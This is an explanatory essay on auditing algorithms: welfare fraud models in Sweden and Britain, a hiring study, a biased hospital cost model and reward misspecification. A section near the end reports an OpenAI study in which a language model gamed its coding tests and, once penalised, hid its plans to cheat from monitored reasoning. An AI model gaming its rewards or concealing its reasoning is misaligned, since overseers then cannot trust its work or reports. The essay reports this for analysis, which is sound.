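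| No degree to degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 times higher for no degree |
| Below to above median income | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 times higher for below median |

The result for women is the hardest to defend, because the agency could not explain it away by choosing a different measure. The model flagged women more often than men, wrongly flagged them more often, and was less often right when it flagged them. The random sample gave no sign that women made more mistakes than men.

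The result for people with a foreign background does depend on the measure. The model wrongly flagged them 2.4 times as often as people with a Swedish background, yet its flags were also 1.2 times as likely to be right about them. Some invented numbers with the same ratios show how this can happen:

| | Swedish background | Foreign background |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Applicants with a mistake | 1,000 | 1,100 |
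| Flagged | 100 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 190 |
| Precision | 20% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The model produces more false alarms in the second group because it flags so many more people there, even though each flag is a little more reliable. Someone who cares only about precision could argue that the model flags people with a Swedish background too readily, since it does so on weaker evidence. As the dispute over COMPAS showed, a model generally cannot equalise every measure when base rates differ.

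Researchers in Denmark proposed another measure that helps decide between these views. It compares a group's share of the flags with its share of the mistakes in a random sample. In the invented example, people with a foreign background make 52% of the mistakes and receive 71% of the flags. The real model also failed this test, because it flagged people with a foreign background for investigation more often than their mistakes would justify. That seems a fair reason to object, even if the model's precision was higher for them.

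The reporters obtained a description of the agency's own fairness test through a records request. A group fails the first step if its share of the cases the model selected is more than double or less than half its share of the randomly selected cases, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, which concerns precision. When the reporters ran the 2017 data through both steps, only people with higher education failed the first, and they passed the second, so the agency would have kept the model unchanged. Lighthouse calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass the first step.

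Eight outside experts, including Chouldechova and Eike Petersen, reviewed parts of the design, methods or results. One of the six measures was Petersen's own. The newsroom also put the data and analysis online, which is a better safeguard than naming the reviewers because anyone who doubts the ratios can recalculate them.

The reporters then checked the fraud figure that the agency used to justify its secrecy. The agency estimates that it wrongly pays out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) of the benefit a year, including 800 million that parents take on purpose. Its staff had checked a random sample of applications for wrongly paid days, but not for intent. The agency counted every application with two or more such days as fraud. Under that rule, almost a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a cutoff of four days, the share would be just over 6%. The agency would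 not explain why it had chosen two.

### The defence that a human decides

The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that its models are more accurate than random selection, and that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relies on the same safeguard. It uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. An advance is a loan that helps new claimants pay their bills until their first regular payment. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), an employee reviews every high-risk request before approving or declining it.

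The first of this defence's two assumptions is that an investigation does not harm an innocent person. The Swedish agency seems unsure of this, since it has a procedure for ensuring that its models select groups equally. When the reporters asked why it needed one, it said only that the procedure was "appropriate". In Britain, officials used to pause flagged claims while they investigated. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that Neil Couling, a senior civil servant, told MPs the department had stopped doing this after complaints from claimants and politicians. People with no other income can fall behind on rent during such a pause, even if officials later clear them. The harm can also be small, since the median delay in 2024–25 was one day for advances that the model flagged and staff approved.

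Interviews can reveal harm that a median delay doesn't measure. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes Jane, a 64-year-old in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts. The department began reviewing her Universal Credit claim in August 2024. She attempted suicide during that review, and her doctor warned officials about the risk. They started another review less than three months after it ended, though they are supposed to wait six months, and one more in November 2026. When she rang the helpline, she says, a worker told her she was getting "free money" and asked what she was moaning about. The department has apologised. Nothing in the article suggests that a model selected Jane, so her case is evidence about reviews, not models. But a model that selects people for reviews may expose more of them to this kind of treatment.

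The other assumption is that the investigator judges the case independently. Burke described an audit in Colorado that found the mere existence of a risk tool made social workers "something like 30%" more likely to rate families as high risk. To guard against this, DWP mixes the model's referrals with randomly chosen low-risk ones, and does not tell staff the score or that a model made the referral. In Sweden, the highest-scoring cases go to investigators who already suspect fraud. If an agency says that its staff make the decisions, Schellmann suggests asking why it spent so much money on rankings that they supposedly ignore.

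Even an independent investigator reviews only the people the model flags, so she can clear those it flagged wrongly but cannot catch the mistakes it missed. Lighthouse found that the Swedish model missed mistakes more often among men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and people with above-median incomes.

### Access in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Britain

Unlike the Swedish reporters, who had outcomes but no model, Lighthouse obtained the code of a model used in Rotterdam to predict welfare fraud, along with its training data and technical documents, for an investigation published with the magazine Wired in 2023. The Wired journalists Couts and Mehrotra explain that this allowed the team to rebuild the tool and test how it worked. With a working copy, a reporter can change one fact about an imaginary claimant and see how the score changes, which the Swedish reporters could not do.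 But the Rotterdam team did not learn whether the people the model flagged had committed fraud, so they could not calculate its real error rates.

The Lighthouse team made many requests for code, data and documents in five countries, according to the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism. The team also helped citizens request their own records under European privacy law. Some of the models the team found used information about people's mental health, their fluency in the language or their clothes.

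Amsterdam's officials were more open. In 2025 Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on the city's attempt to build a fair welfare model, which it had tried on real applications and then abandoned. Reporters could therefore describe the choices officials had made and why the project failed, as well as the finished model's statistics.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave outsiders access to neither its fraud-detection model nor individual cases. A minister had told Parliament that publishing details of the trials would help fraudsters, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had said only that a fairness analysis raised no "immediate concerns", and had kept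 the results secret. The charity eventually obtained an 11-page internal review, dated February 2024, through a freedom-of-information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the review had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

The release had consequences. As Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* recounts, a committee of MPs that had heard the charity's evidence criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department then promised to publish its analysis of bias. The July 2025 assessment compares how often the model referred each group with how often staff refused the requests it had referred:

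- Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have a request referred, and referrals were about equally likely to be correct for both (a ratio of 0.97).
- Claimants aged 66 or over were 49.24 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have a request referred, and the referrals were only 0.23 times as likely to be correct. This group made up just 0.1% of the data.

The department did not publish false positive rates, but a reader can estimate how they differed by nationality. If referrals were equally precise for both groups and few people in either group committed fraud, the model referred honest non-UK nationals about 2.3 times as often as honest UK nationals. The department saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" in these results but said it would retrain the model.

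The Canary (2025), a left-wing news site, quoted the Telegraph as reporting that over-66s and non-British nationals were both 49 times more likely to have a request referred. That figure is more than 20 times too high for non-British nationals.

The published analysis omits race, sex and disability because too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered the department's equality questions. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Trendall also reports that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, and that the department would not say whether this exceeded the cost.

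The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, has seen more than any reporter. According to its case summary, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the department showed IMA staff classified material that satisfied them that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model", and they closed the case. The public cannot check that material. Even without using nationality, a model can flag foreigners more often if it relies on facts that are more common among them. The department's own ratio of 2.27 shows that the outcome was unequal, whatever inputs the model used.

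### The October answer and the November test

Reporters need to read official statements as carefully as statistics. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had "referred for investigation" each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. The reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and stated that the department does not use such models to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

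The minister's answer is narrower than the question. Spencer had asked about "investigation", but the minister referred to "fraud investigation" and added the word "directly".

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record from December 2025, lists the tool's purpose as fraud prevention and its output as the "probability of UC Advance being fraudulent". High-risk requests go to an employee for a decision. The department's answer to Spencer can still be literally true if a check before payment does not count as a fraud investigation, or if a request for an advance is not a claim. Trendall had reported in April that the model was still in use, and in July the department's most senior official had written to MPs about its effectiveness, in DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). So the department could have given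 Spencer some figures, including the referral ratios it had already published, and explained why they did not quite fit his question.

The answer then listed the department's measures against fraud and error, including Targeted Case Reviews, which check Universal Credit claims "at risk of being incorrect". Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for those reviews. The department said AI would only help select cases and staff would make all the decisions.

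Both statements can be true, because the department does not call a case review a fraud investigation. But someone who read only the October answer would probably have concluded that AI played no part in choosing whom to check. A case review team contacted Jane in November, and the official name of the process makes little difference to a claimant who must produce documents or repay money. The plans were also partly public already, because The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* had reported that the department was developing models for undeclared partners, self-employment and savings.

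A reporter who wants a clearer answer could avoid the word "investigation" and ask how many people any model, including one still being trialled, has selected for any check by staff.

### A hiring study with the vendor's help

Academics can sometimes get data that a company would not give to a newsroom. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the hiring-software company pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks, and a model compared their play with that of people already in the job to determine whether to recommend them. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

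The measure came from American employment law, under which regulators may investigate if an employer selects one racial group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all the applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. The researchers then tested each position separately, as they think the guidance requires. They had enough data on Black applicants to test 772 of the 1,746 positions, and 10.62% of those failed after a correction for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. Without the correction, 17.6% would have failed.

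The business magazine Fortune covered the study in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), under a headline ending "over 25% of Black applicants tainted by bias". The article's text is more accurate than the headline. The study found that 25.87% of the *applications* from Black applicants went to positions that failed the test, and that 30.7% of Black *applicants* applied to at least one such position.

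The word "tainted" is also a problem, because the 25.87% includes people whom the model recommended. The researchers estimated that if the model had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded at this stage. That is about 7% of all applications from Black applicants, which is still serious, but a headline with 7% would have left a different impression.

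Because pymetrics cooperated, the researchers could also run an experiment that would have been impossible with a records request alone. They had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, as if each person had applied for every job. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Among people who had actually applied to ten positions, however, 4% got none, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. This pattern matters because one company's software can shut the same person out of many employers.

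About 60% of applicants had no race on record, so the researchers expect they undercounted the affected positions. They also did not test whether the games predict success at work, so they cannot say how many good candidates the models rejected.

### What such methods cannot show

The Swedish data show that the model treated groups differently, but not why. It might have relied on income, the pattern of past claims or something else that differs between men and women, and each would need a different fix. Because each version of the file had only one characteristic, the reporters could not test whether women with a foreign background fared worse than other women. The cases date from 2017 and the agency refused to release newer ones, so the data don't show whether the model has since become fairer or less fair.

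The outcomes in the file are the mistakes that investigators found, which may differ from the mistakes that parents made. If investigators look harder at some groups, or are stricter with them, even a random sample will make those groups appear more careless. The data also don't distinguish parents who miscounted days from parents who lied.

Comparing groups also does not show what would happen without the model. DWP says that its model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as random checks. Random checks would treat every group alike, but officials would have to question many more honest people to find as many wrong payments. Officials might instead go back to choosing cases by hand, and neither the Swedish nor the British data show whether they would choose more fairly. To find out, an agency would have to let staff and the model each select cases from the same pool, investigate both sets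 along with a random sample, and publish the results by group.

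## Accounts of models that pursue the wrong goal

The reporters in Sweden could show that a welfare model treated groups unequally, but not why, because they never obtained the model. Researchers who had access to an American hospital model traced its inequality to its target. The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the model predicted which patients would cost the most.

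### Two patients and a perfect model

Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing help to its sickest patients. Two of them are equally ill. The first sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $5,000 a year. The second lives far from the clinic and gets less care, which costs $3,000 a year. A model predicts both costs exactly, and the hospital helps everyone whose predicted cost is above $4,000, so only the first patient gets a nurse.

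When a tester compares this model's predictions with costs, it makes no errors by the measures from the COMPAS dispute. It has no false positives or false negatives, and its precision is 100%. More data would not help, because there are no errors to correct. The problem appears only when someone compares the scores with how ill people are. If the second patient always gets $2,000 less care than the first would for the same illness, she will qualify only when she is so ill that the first patient's care would cost more than $6,000 for that illness.

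Cost is a proxy for illness here, as arrests are for crime. Designers use proxies because they can fit a model only to recorded data, and insurers record bills more reliably than anyone records medical need.

In Literary Hub's *How Can Machines Learn Human Values?*, an interview about *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian describes two parts of a machine learning system. The training set is the collection of examples that programmers fit the system to. One widely used set of face photographs, taken from news sites, had twice as many pictures of George W. Bush as of all Black women combined. Adding photographs would fix that. The objective function is the formula for what the system should maximise or minimise. If it contains the wrong quantity, adding examples does not help.

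### The hospital model

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial model that predicts cost. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million Americans a year. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study for their data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The study covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

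The model did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally good for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia were worse too.

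Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted cost accurately understated how ill Black patients were. Its scores were badly calibrated for health, even though they were well calibrated for cost. Defenders of COMPAS had relied on calibration, but calibration doesn't show whether a model is predicting the right outcome.

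Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why Black patients cost less. They suggest poverty, which can make it harder to travel or take time off work, as well as discrimination by doctors and mistrust of them. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was also Black.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table covers the patients with the top 3% of scores from each model.

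| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its designers had trained it to find, but the differences were modest. The racial make-up of the group varied far more, with the share in the last row nearly double that in the first. Someone who checked only overall accuracy could have defended any of the three targets.

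Doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores. The difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

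When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this on existing records and hoped to build the change into a later version of the product.

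### How others described the study

The Washington Post's headline was "Racial bias in a medical algorithm favors white patients over sicker black patients", and The Wall Street Journal's was "Researchers Find Racial Bias in Hospital Algorithm". Both are fair, and the Post's includes the comparison with sicker patients, on which the finding depends. But both headlines, like the study's own title, describe the bias without mentioning cost, the wrong goal that caused it according to the study.

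That choice affects which remedy readers expect. This model's data never included race, and the fix was to change what it was trained to predict. A reader who knows only that the model was racially biased might instead expect engineers to remove race from its data.

The computer scientist Matt Kusner and the statistician Joshua Loftus did explain the role of cost, in a 2020 comment in Nature that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint. They wrote that Black patients' costs "have historically been lower" because systemic racism had impeded their access to treatment. But in the hospital's data, Black patients cost more on average ($8,442, compared with $7,540 for white patients) and had more chronic illnesses. They cost less only when compared with white patients who were equally ill. The model also gave Black patients a slightly higher average score than white patients, but not high enough for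 how ill they were. A reader of the shorter version might conclude instead that their scores were low.

In a simulation, the study's researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of the patients whom the hospital would put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract calls this share "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which could be misread to mean that nearly half of all Black patients would get help. The best of the models the researchers actually built raised the share to 26.7%.

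### Goodhart's law

Cost was a poor measure of illness before anyone built a model to predict it, but other proxies start out as good measures and get worse because people use them. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

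In *#92*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian describes how his friend Tom Griffiths praised his young daughter for sweeping the floor with a toy brush and putting the dirt in the bin. She promptly tipped the dirt back onto the floor so that she could sweep it up again. Until then, sweeping had been a good sign that the floor was getting cleaner. Christian advises praising the clean floor rather than the sweeping.

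Patients at the hospital did not run up medical bills to get a nurse, but such manipulation could happen if, for example, clinics learned that extra tests raised their patients' scores. A hospital can replace a bad proxy with a better one and check the result, but a proxy that people have a reason to manipulate needs checking for as long as it is in use.

### Wiener and the stories about wishes

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), gave the classic statement of the wrong-goal account in a 1960 essay in Science, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He warned that if people use a machine that works too fast for them to interrupt in time, they should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output.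 The unsold bottles may bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production.

Wiener also used the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot remember how to stop it and floods the house. Most people know the story from the 1940 Disney film *Fantasia*, which took it from a poem by Goethe. Christian still pairs it with the essay. He brought up the essay about seven minutes into a podcast interview, Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute's *Aligning AI with our values* (2021), and the story a minute later, according to the interview's notes.

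King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, gets exactly that and finds that he cannot eat. He asked for the wrong thing, whereas the apprentice did want water but lacked the command to stop. Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a paperclip maker is closer to Wiener's factory. Someone tells an extremely capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the whole Earth into paperclips. The goal is harmless in moderation, and the danger comes from the machine's power and the lack of a limit, so people use the example mostly in arguments about extinction.

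These stories differ from decisions about people in one important respect, which is that the person who chooses the goal is harmed by it. Midas starves, the apprentice nearly drowns and the factory owner goes bankrupt, so each soon learns of the mistake and has a strong reason to correct it. In the hospital case, a company chose the target and hospitals paid for the model, but the harm fell on sick patients, who went without a nurse. Those patients could not see that a target existed, and it took outside researchers with unusual access to find the problem.

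Christian has a similar complaint about research papers, which often describe one human, H, who builds one robot, R, to carry out H's wishes. He told Wiblin and Harris that this setup did not match GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, because its users could not retrain it and the company that owned it could cut off their access.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Other stories come from real experiments, mostly in reinforcement learning. In this method, programmers give a program points, called rewards, for good results instead of showing it the right answers. The program tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), an article for a Danish physics magazine, Randløv (1998) explains that the method is appealing because the trainer has to specify only which situations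 are good and which to avoid. A program can therefore learn to do things that no human knows how to do. Her simulated bicycle fell over about 500 times before the program could keep it upright for 1,000 seconds.

A penalty for falling was enough to teach the program to balance. Teaching a program to ride to a target 1,000 metres away is harder, because a beginner almost never gets there by chance and so earns nothing. In Christian's version, the researchers added points for progress towards the target and left the program running. They came back "after the long weekend" to find it riding in circles "as quickly as possible". It earned points on the half of each circle that led towards the target and lost none on the other half.

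*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) is the original account. In their first experiments, the researchers rewarded the program for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it drove in circles around its starting point. The relevant passage appears in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides.

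The passage does not mention a weekend or high speed. The circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres, so the smallest was about 125 metres around. The program in Randløv's article could turn the handlebars and lean but could not pedal or brake. If the later experiments used the same controls, the program could not have sped up.

Christian also leaves out that Randløv and Alstrøm report solving the whole problem, including the drive to the goal. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, was less impressed by what appears to be the same system, which needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line. Even so, the circles were an early mistake that the researchers noticed and understood.

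Klassen uses a simplified problem to show why it happened. The program loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The trainer can add 3 points for every step forward, and can also choose to subtract 3 for every step back.

| Rewards | One step forward | One step back | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus for going forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Bonus, and equal penalty for going back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

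With only the bonus, the program gains a point every time it goes forward and back, so it can eventually earn more than 100 points without arriving. The penalty cancels the point it gains each time.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this remedy. The trainer gives every situation s a value Φ(s), for example according to how close it is to the goal. When the program moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives an extra reward:

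**F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

Here γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the extra rewards cancel out over any loop and add up to the same total on every route from the start to the goal. They can speed up learning but cannot change which behaviour is best. The proof also covers discounts below 1.

This result shows how to keep badly designed hints from undermining a correct goal. It would not have helped the hospital, where the goal itself was cost rather than a better measure of need.

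### Starving agents and missing tanks

Christian's second story comes from an experiment by David Ackley and Michael Littman in the early 1990s. Simulated creatures lived on a grid with food, trees and predators. Each inherited likes and dislikes from its parents, with random mutations, and learned during its life to get more of what it liked. Some inherited a liking for trees, which happened to protect them from predators. With age they got so good at staying near trees that they never left, and starved. Ackley called this "tree senility". It did little harm to the population, because the creatures that starved were already too old to reproduce.

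The summary on the episode's page is less accurate than Christian's account. It describes the creatures as living in trees "to escape predators" until they "forget how to leave". In his account, they did not know that trees protected them, and they forgot nothing. They had become better at pursuing an inherited goal that matched survival only up to a point.

The anecdote omits the experiment's main result, which was that populations that could both evolve and learn survived better than populations that could do only one. Christian also describes how a goal that looks wrong can work better than the obvious one. Creatures that simply liked food sometimes ate everything and later starved. The most successful creatures liked food only when they approached it from the north or south, which slowed down their eating.

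A third popular story, unlike the first two, probably does not come from a real experiment. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. It seems to work perfectly until someone realises that the pictures with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, so the network has learned to tell sunny weather from cloudy. Tellers disagree about whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert's book of the same year repeats it without calling it one. In 1964, Laveen Kanal and a colleague described a real project to find tanks in aerial photographs. It shares some details with the story, but Kanal recalled that it worked well.

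### A language model that cheated on its tests

The same problem has appeared in language models, which companies now train with reinforcement learning. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which describes a model that earned rewards during training when its code passed automatic tests. The model learned ways to get credit without solving the coding problem, such as ending the program before all the tests had run.

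The researchers could often catch the cheating because the model wrote out its reasoning first, sometimes including a plan to cheat. When they added a strong penalty for such plans, the model learned to leave them out and still cheated at a significant rate. Reasoning that didn't mention cheating was also a poor proxy for honest work.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, since passing the tests was good evidence of working code until training rewarded it. It resembles the hospital case less than popular accounts may suggest, although Christian sees both as part of one larger problem. The hospital model produced the estimates its designers had asked for, and they could fix it by asking for something else. It exploited nothing, took no actions and had no way to raise anyone's costs. The language model could act on the process that scored it, so its trainers have to anticipate exploits they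 have not yet seen.

### When someone wanted the result

The wrong-goal account is most convincing when everyone would accept a better measure if they had one. The hospital study mostly meets that condition, since the manufacturer confirmed the problem and worked on a new target. But Obermeyer and colleagues concede that the programme exists partly to save money, which made cost a reasonable thing to predict, so the model may have been doing what its buyers wanted.

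The table of targets suggests that even a hospital that cared only about savings had a reason to change the target. Such programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and the model fitted to avoidable costs found 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the model fitted to total cost. It also raised the Black share of the group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

Christian's account of social media notifications is a harder case. Companies used to send the notification that they predicted a user was most likely to tap. Some users got fed up and turned notifications off, so the companies lost their attention. Facebook switched to reinforcement learning, which takes such later losses into account, using the same method that the AI company DeepMind had used to play Atari video games. "We are the Atari game in that situation," Christian said. The switch corrected a goal that had failed to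 serve Facebook's own interests. If users now spend more time on their phones than they would like, the system may be working as the company intended, and calling it misaligned would wrongly present a business decision as a technical fault.

It can be hard to tell whether an agency chose a flawed measure by mistake or on purpose. The Swedish benefits agency's two-day rule for counting fraud was a crude proxy for intent, but it also produced a high estimate that helped the agency justify its secrecy. A reporter who writes that the agency measured the wrong thing assumes that it wanted an accurate count of fraud.

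In other cases, people don't agree on the goal. Wiener wrote of the purpose "we" desire, and Christian describes machine learning as getting systems to do what "we" want, but a defendant, a prosecutor and a shopkeeper may want different things from a bail tool. Even if the tool predicted crime instead of arrests, they would still disagree about how many people a court should detain to prevent one offence.

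The hospital's programme raises a less obvious version of this question. Its places should presumably go to the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest. But a nurse's help might benefit someone with a moderate illness more than someone whose condition nobody can improve, so counting chronic conditions is not enough to decide who should come first. The count may also miss people who rarely see a doctor, since their records leave out undiagnosed conditions.

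Some researchers want systems to infer their goals instead of following a formula. Christian describes inverse reward design, a proposal in which a system treats the reward its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wants, and requests guidance when a new situation makes that unclear. This could have helped with the bicycle, whose designers knew where they wanted it to go. It would be less useful in a hospital where the finance department and the patients want different things, because someone would still have to decide whose guidance the system should request.

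Kusner and Loftus recommend that developers work with the people a model is likely to affect, and they warn that some problems should not be addressed with a model at all. They think a more accurate model for predicting crime would not resolve many of the ethical concerns about policing. They also propose a rotating panel, made up of people from different fields and people affected by models' decisions, to investigate the effects of those decisions.

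## Accounts of models trusted more than they deserve

A better target does little good if officials believe a model's answers too readily. Writers who make this complaint often start with the British statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful," which he meant as a defence of models.

### From a statistician's advice to a question about power

In *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), a post on the blog of the software company SAS, Rick Wicklin traces the first half of the remark to a 1976 article and the whole of it to a 1978 talk. In the article, Box told scientists that they could not reach a correct model by making it more elaborate, and that they should look for a simple one and stay alert to what was "importantly wrong" with it. Nature contains no perfectly straight lines, he wrote, yet a statistician who assumes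 one can often get results close enough to use.

The scientist Box describes chooses a model, tests it against new data and drops it if it fails. People scored by a court or welfare office can't do any of this, and the officials who could do it may have little reason to. Ezra Klein interviewed Brian Christian for his New York Times podcast in 2021, and the episode's title, *If ‘All Models Are Wrong,’ Why Do We Give Them So Much Power?*, turns Box's remark into a question about this imbalance.

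*Revisiting 'All Models are wrong, some are useful'* (2022), a response to the interview, adds that Box had in mind formulas that a person could write down and study, which is rarely possible with a neural network. But many tools that affect people's lives are as simple as the formulas Box used. For example, the nine weights of the Public Safety Assessment fit on one page, but a judge can still rely on them too much.

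### O'Neil's three tests

Cathy O'Neil taught mathematics and worked for a hedge fund before she wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. She gives that name to models that operate on a large scale, are opaque to the people they affect, and do damage by working against those people's interests.

O'Neil's best-known line is that models are "opinions embedded in mathematics". Somebody has to decide what a model predicts, which facts it uses and which errors are tolerable. In an interview with the Los Angeles Times (2016), she gave the example of AURA, a tool that Los Angeles County was considering for scoring children's risk of abuse. Setting its threshold would mean trading needless investigations of parents against missed cases of abuse, and O'Neil said a data scientist should not make that choice. She wants algorithms to be "formal versions of conversations that have already taken place".

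New York City graded teachers with a "value-added" model, which estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, but teachers could not follow the reasoning behind their ratings. O'Neil tried and failed to get the source code. She found that the education department could not explain the scores because nobody in the city had the formula. Officials sometimes defend such secrecy by arguing that teachers would game a formula they understood. O'Neil replied that people can game a model only if it is weak, and that anyone whose job depends on a weak model deserves to know.

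The three tests work better as a guide to what to demand of a model than as a definition. O'Neil argues that a widespread, secret model must be obviously harmless, and that the owners of a model that could do harm must open it up. By that standard, COMPAS is unacceptable because Northpointe keeps its calculation secret, while the Public Safety Assessment passes the openness test and people can argue about the rest.

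The tests are a rather loose definition. Owen King, who reviewed the book for Loyola University Chicago, observes that they do not explain how harmful models come about, and that "weapons" is misleading because most of the damage is accidental. In the same newspaper interview, O'Neil said she had come to see political polls as another example, since people may not bother to vote if they think their candidate is sure to win, and she suggested giving up polls altogether. If polls count, the category seems to cover almost anything influential, hard to inspect and arguably harmful. To judge a particular model, it helps to know why people trust it too much.

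### Predictions that create their own evidence

Some models help produce the data that seem to prove them right. In O'Neil's example, as King retells it, police have made many arrests for vagrancy and marijuana in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood, so their software recommends more patrols there. The extra officers make more arrests, and the software recommends still more patrols.

This can happen even if two places are identical. Suppose Districts A and B have equal crime, but police happen to have recorded 6 incidents in A and 4 in B. Every day, the department's only patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents and records one more there.

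| | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| After 10 days | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| After 50 days | 56 | 4 | 93% |
| After 100 days | 106 | 4 | 96% |

The patrol never visits B, so nothing can correct the record. Anyone who saw only the final figures would conclude that A had about 26 times as much crime as B, and that the department had sent its patrol to the right place every day. If the patrol had alternated between the districts, the record would be 56 to 54.

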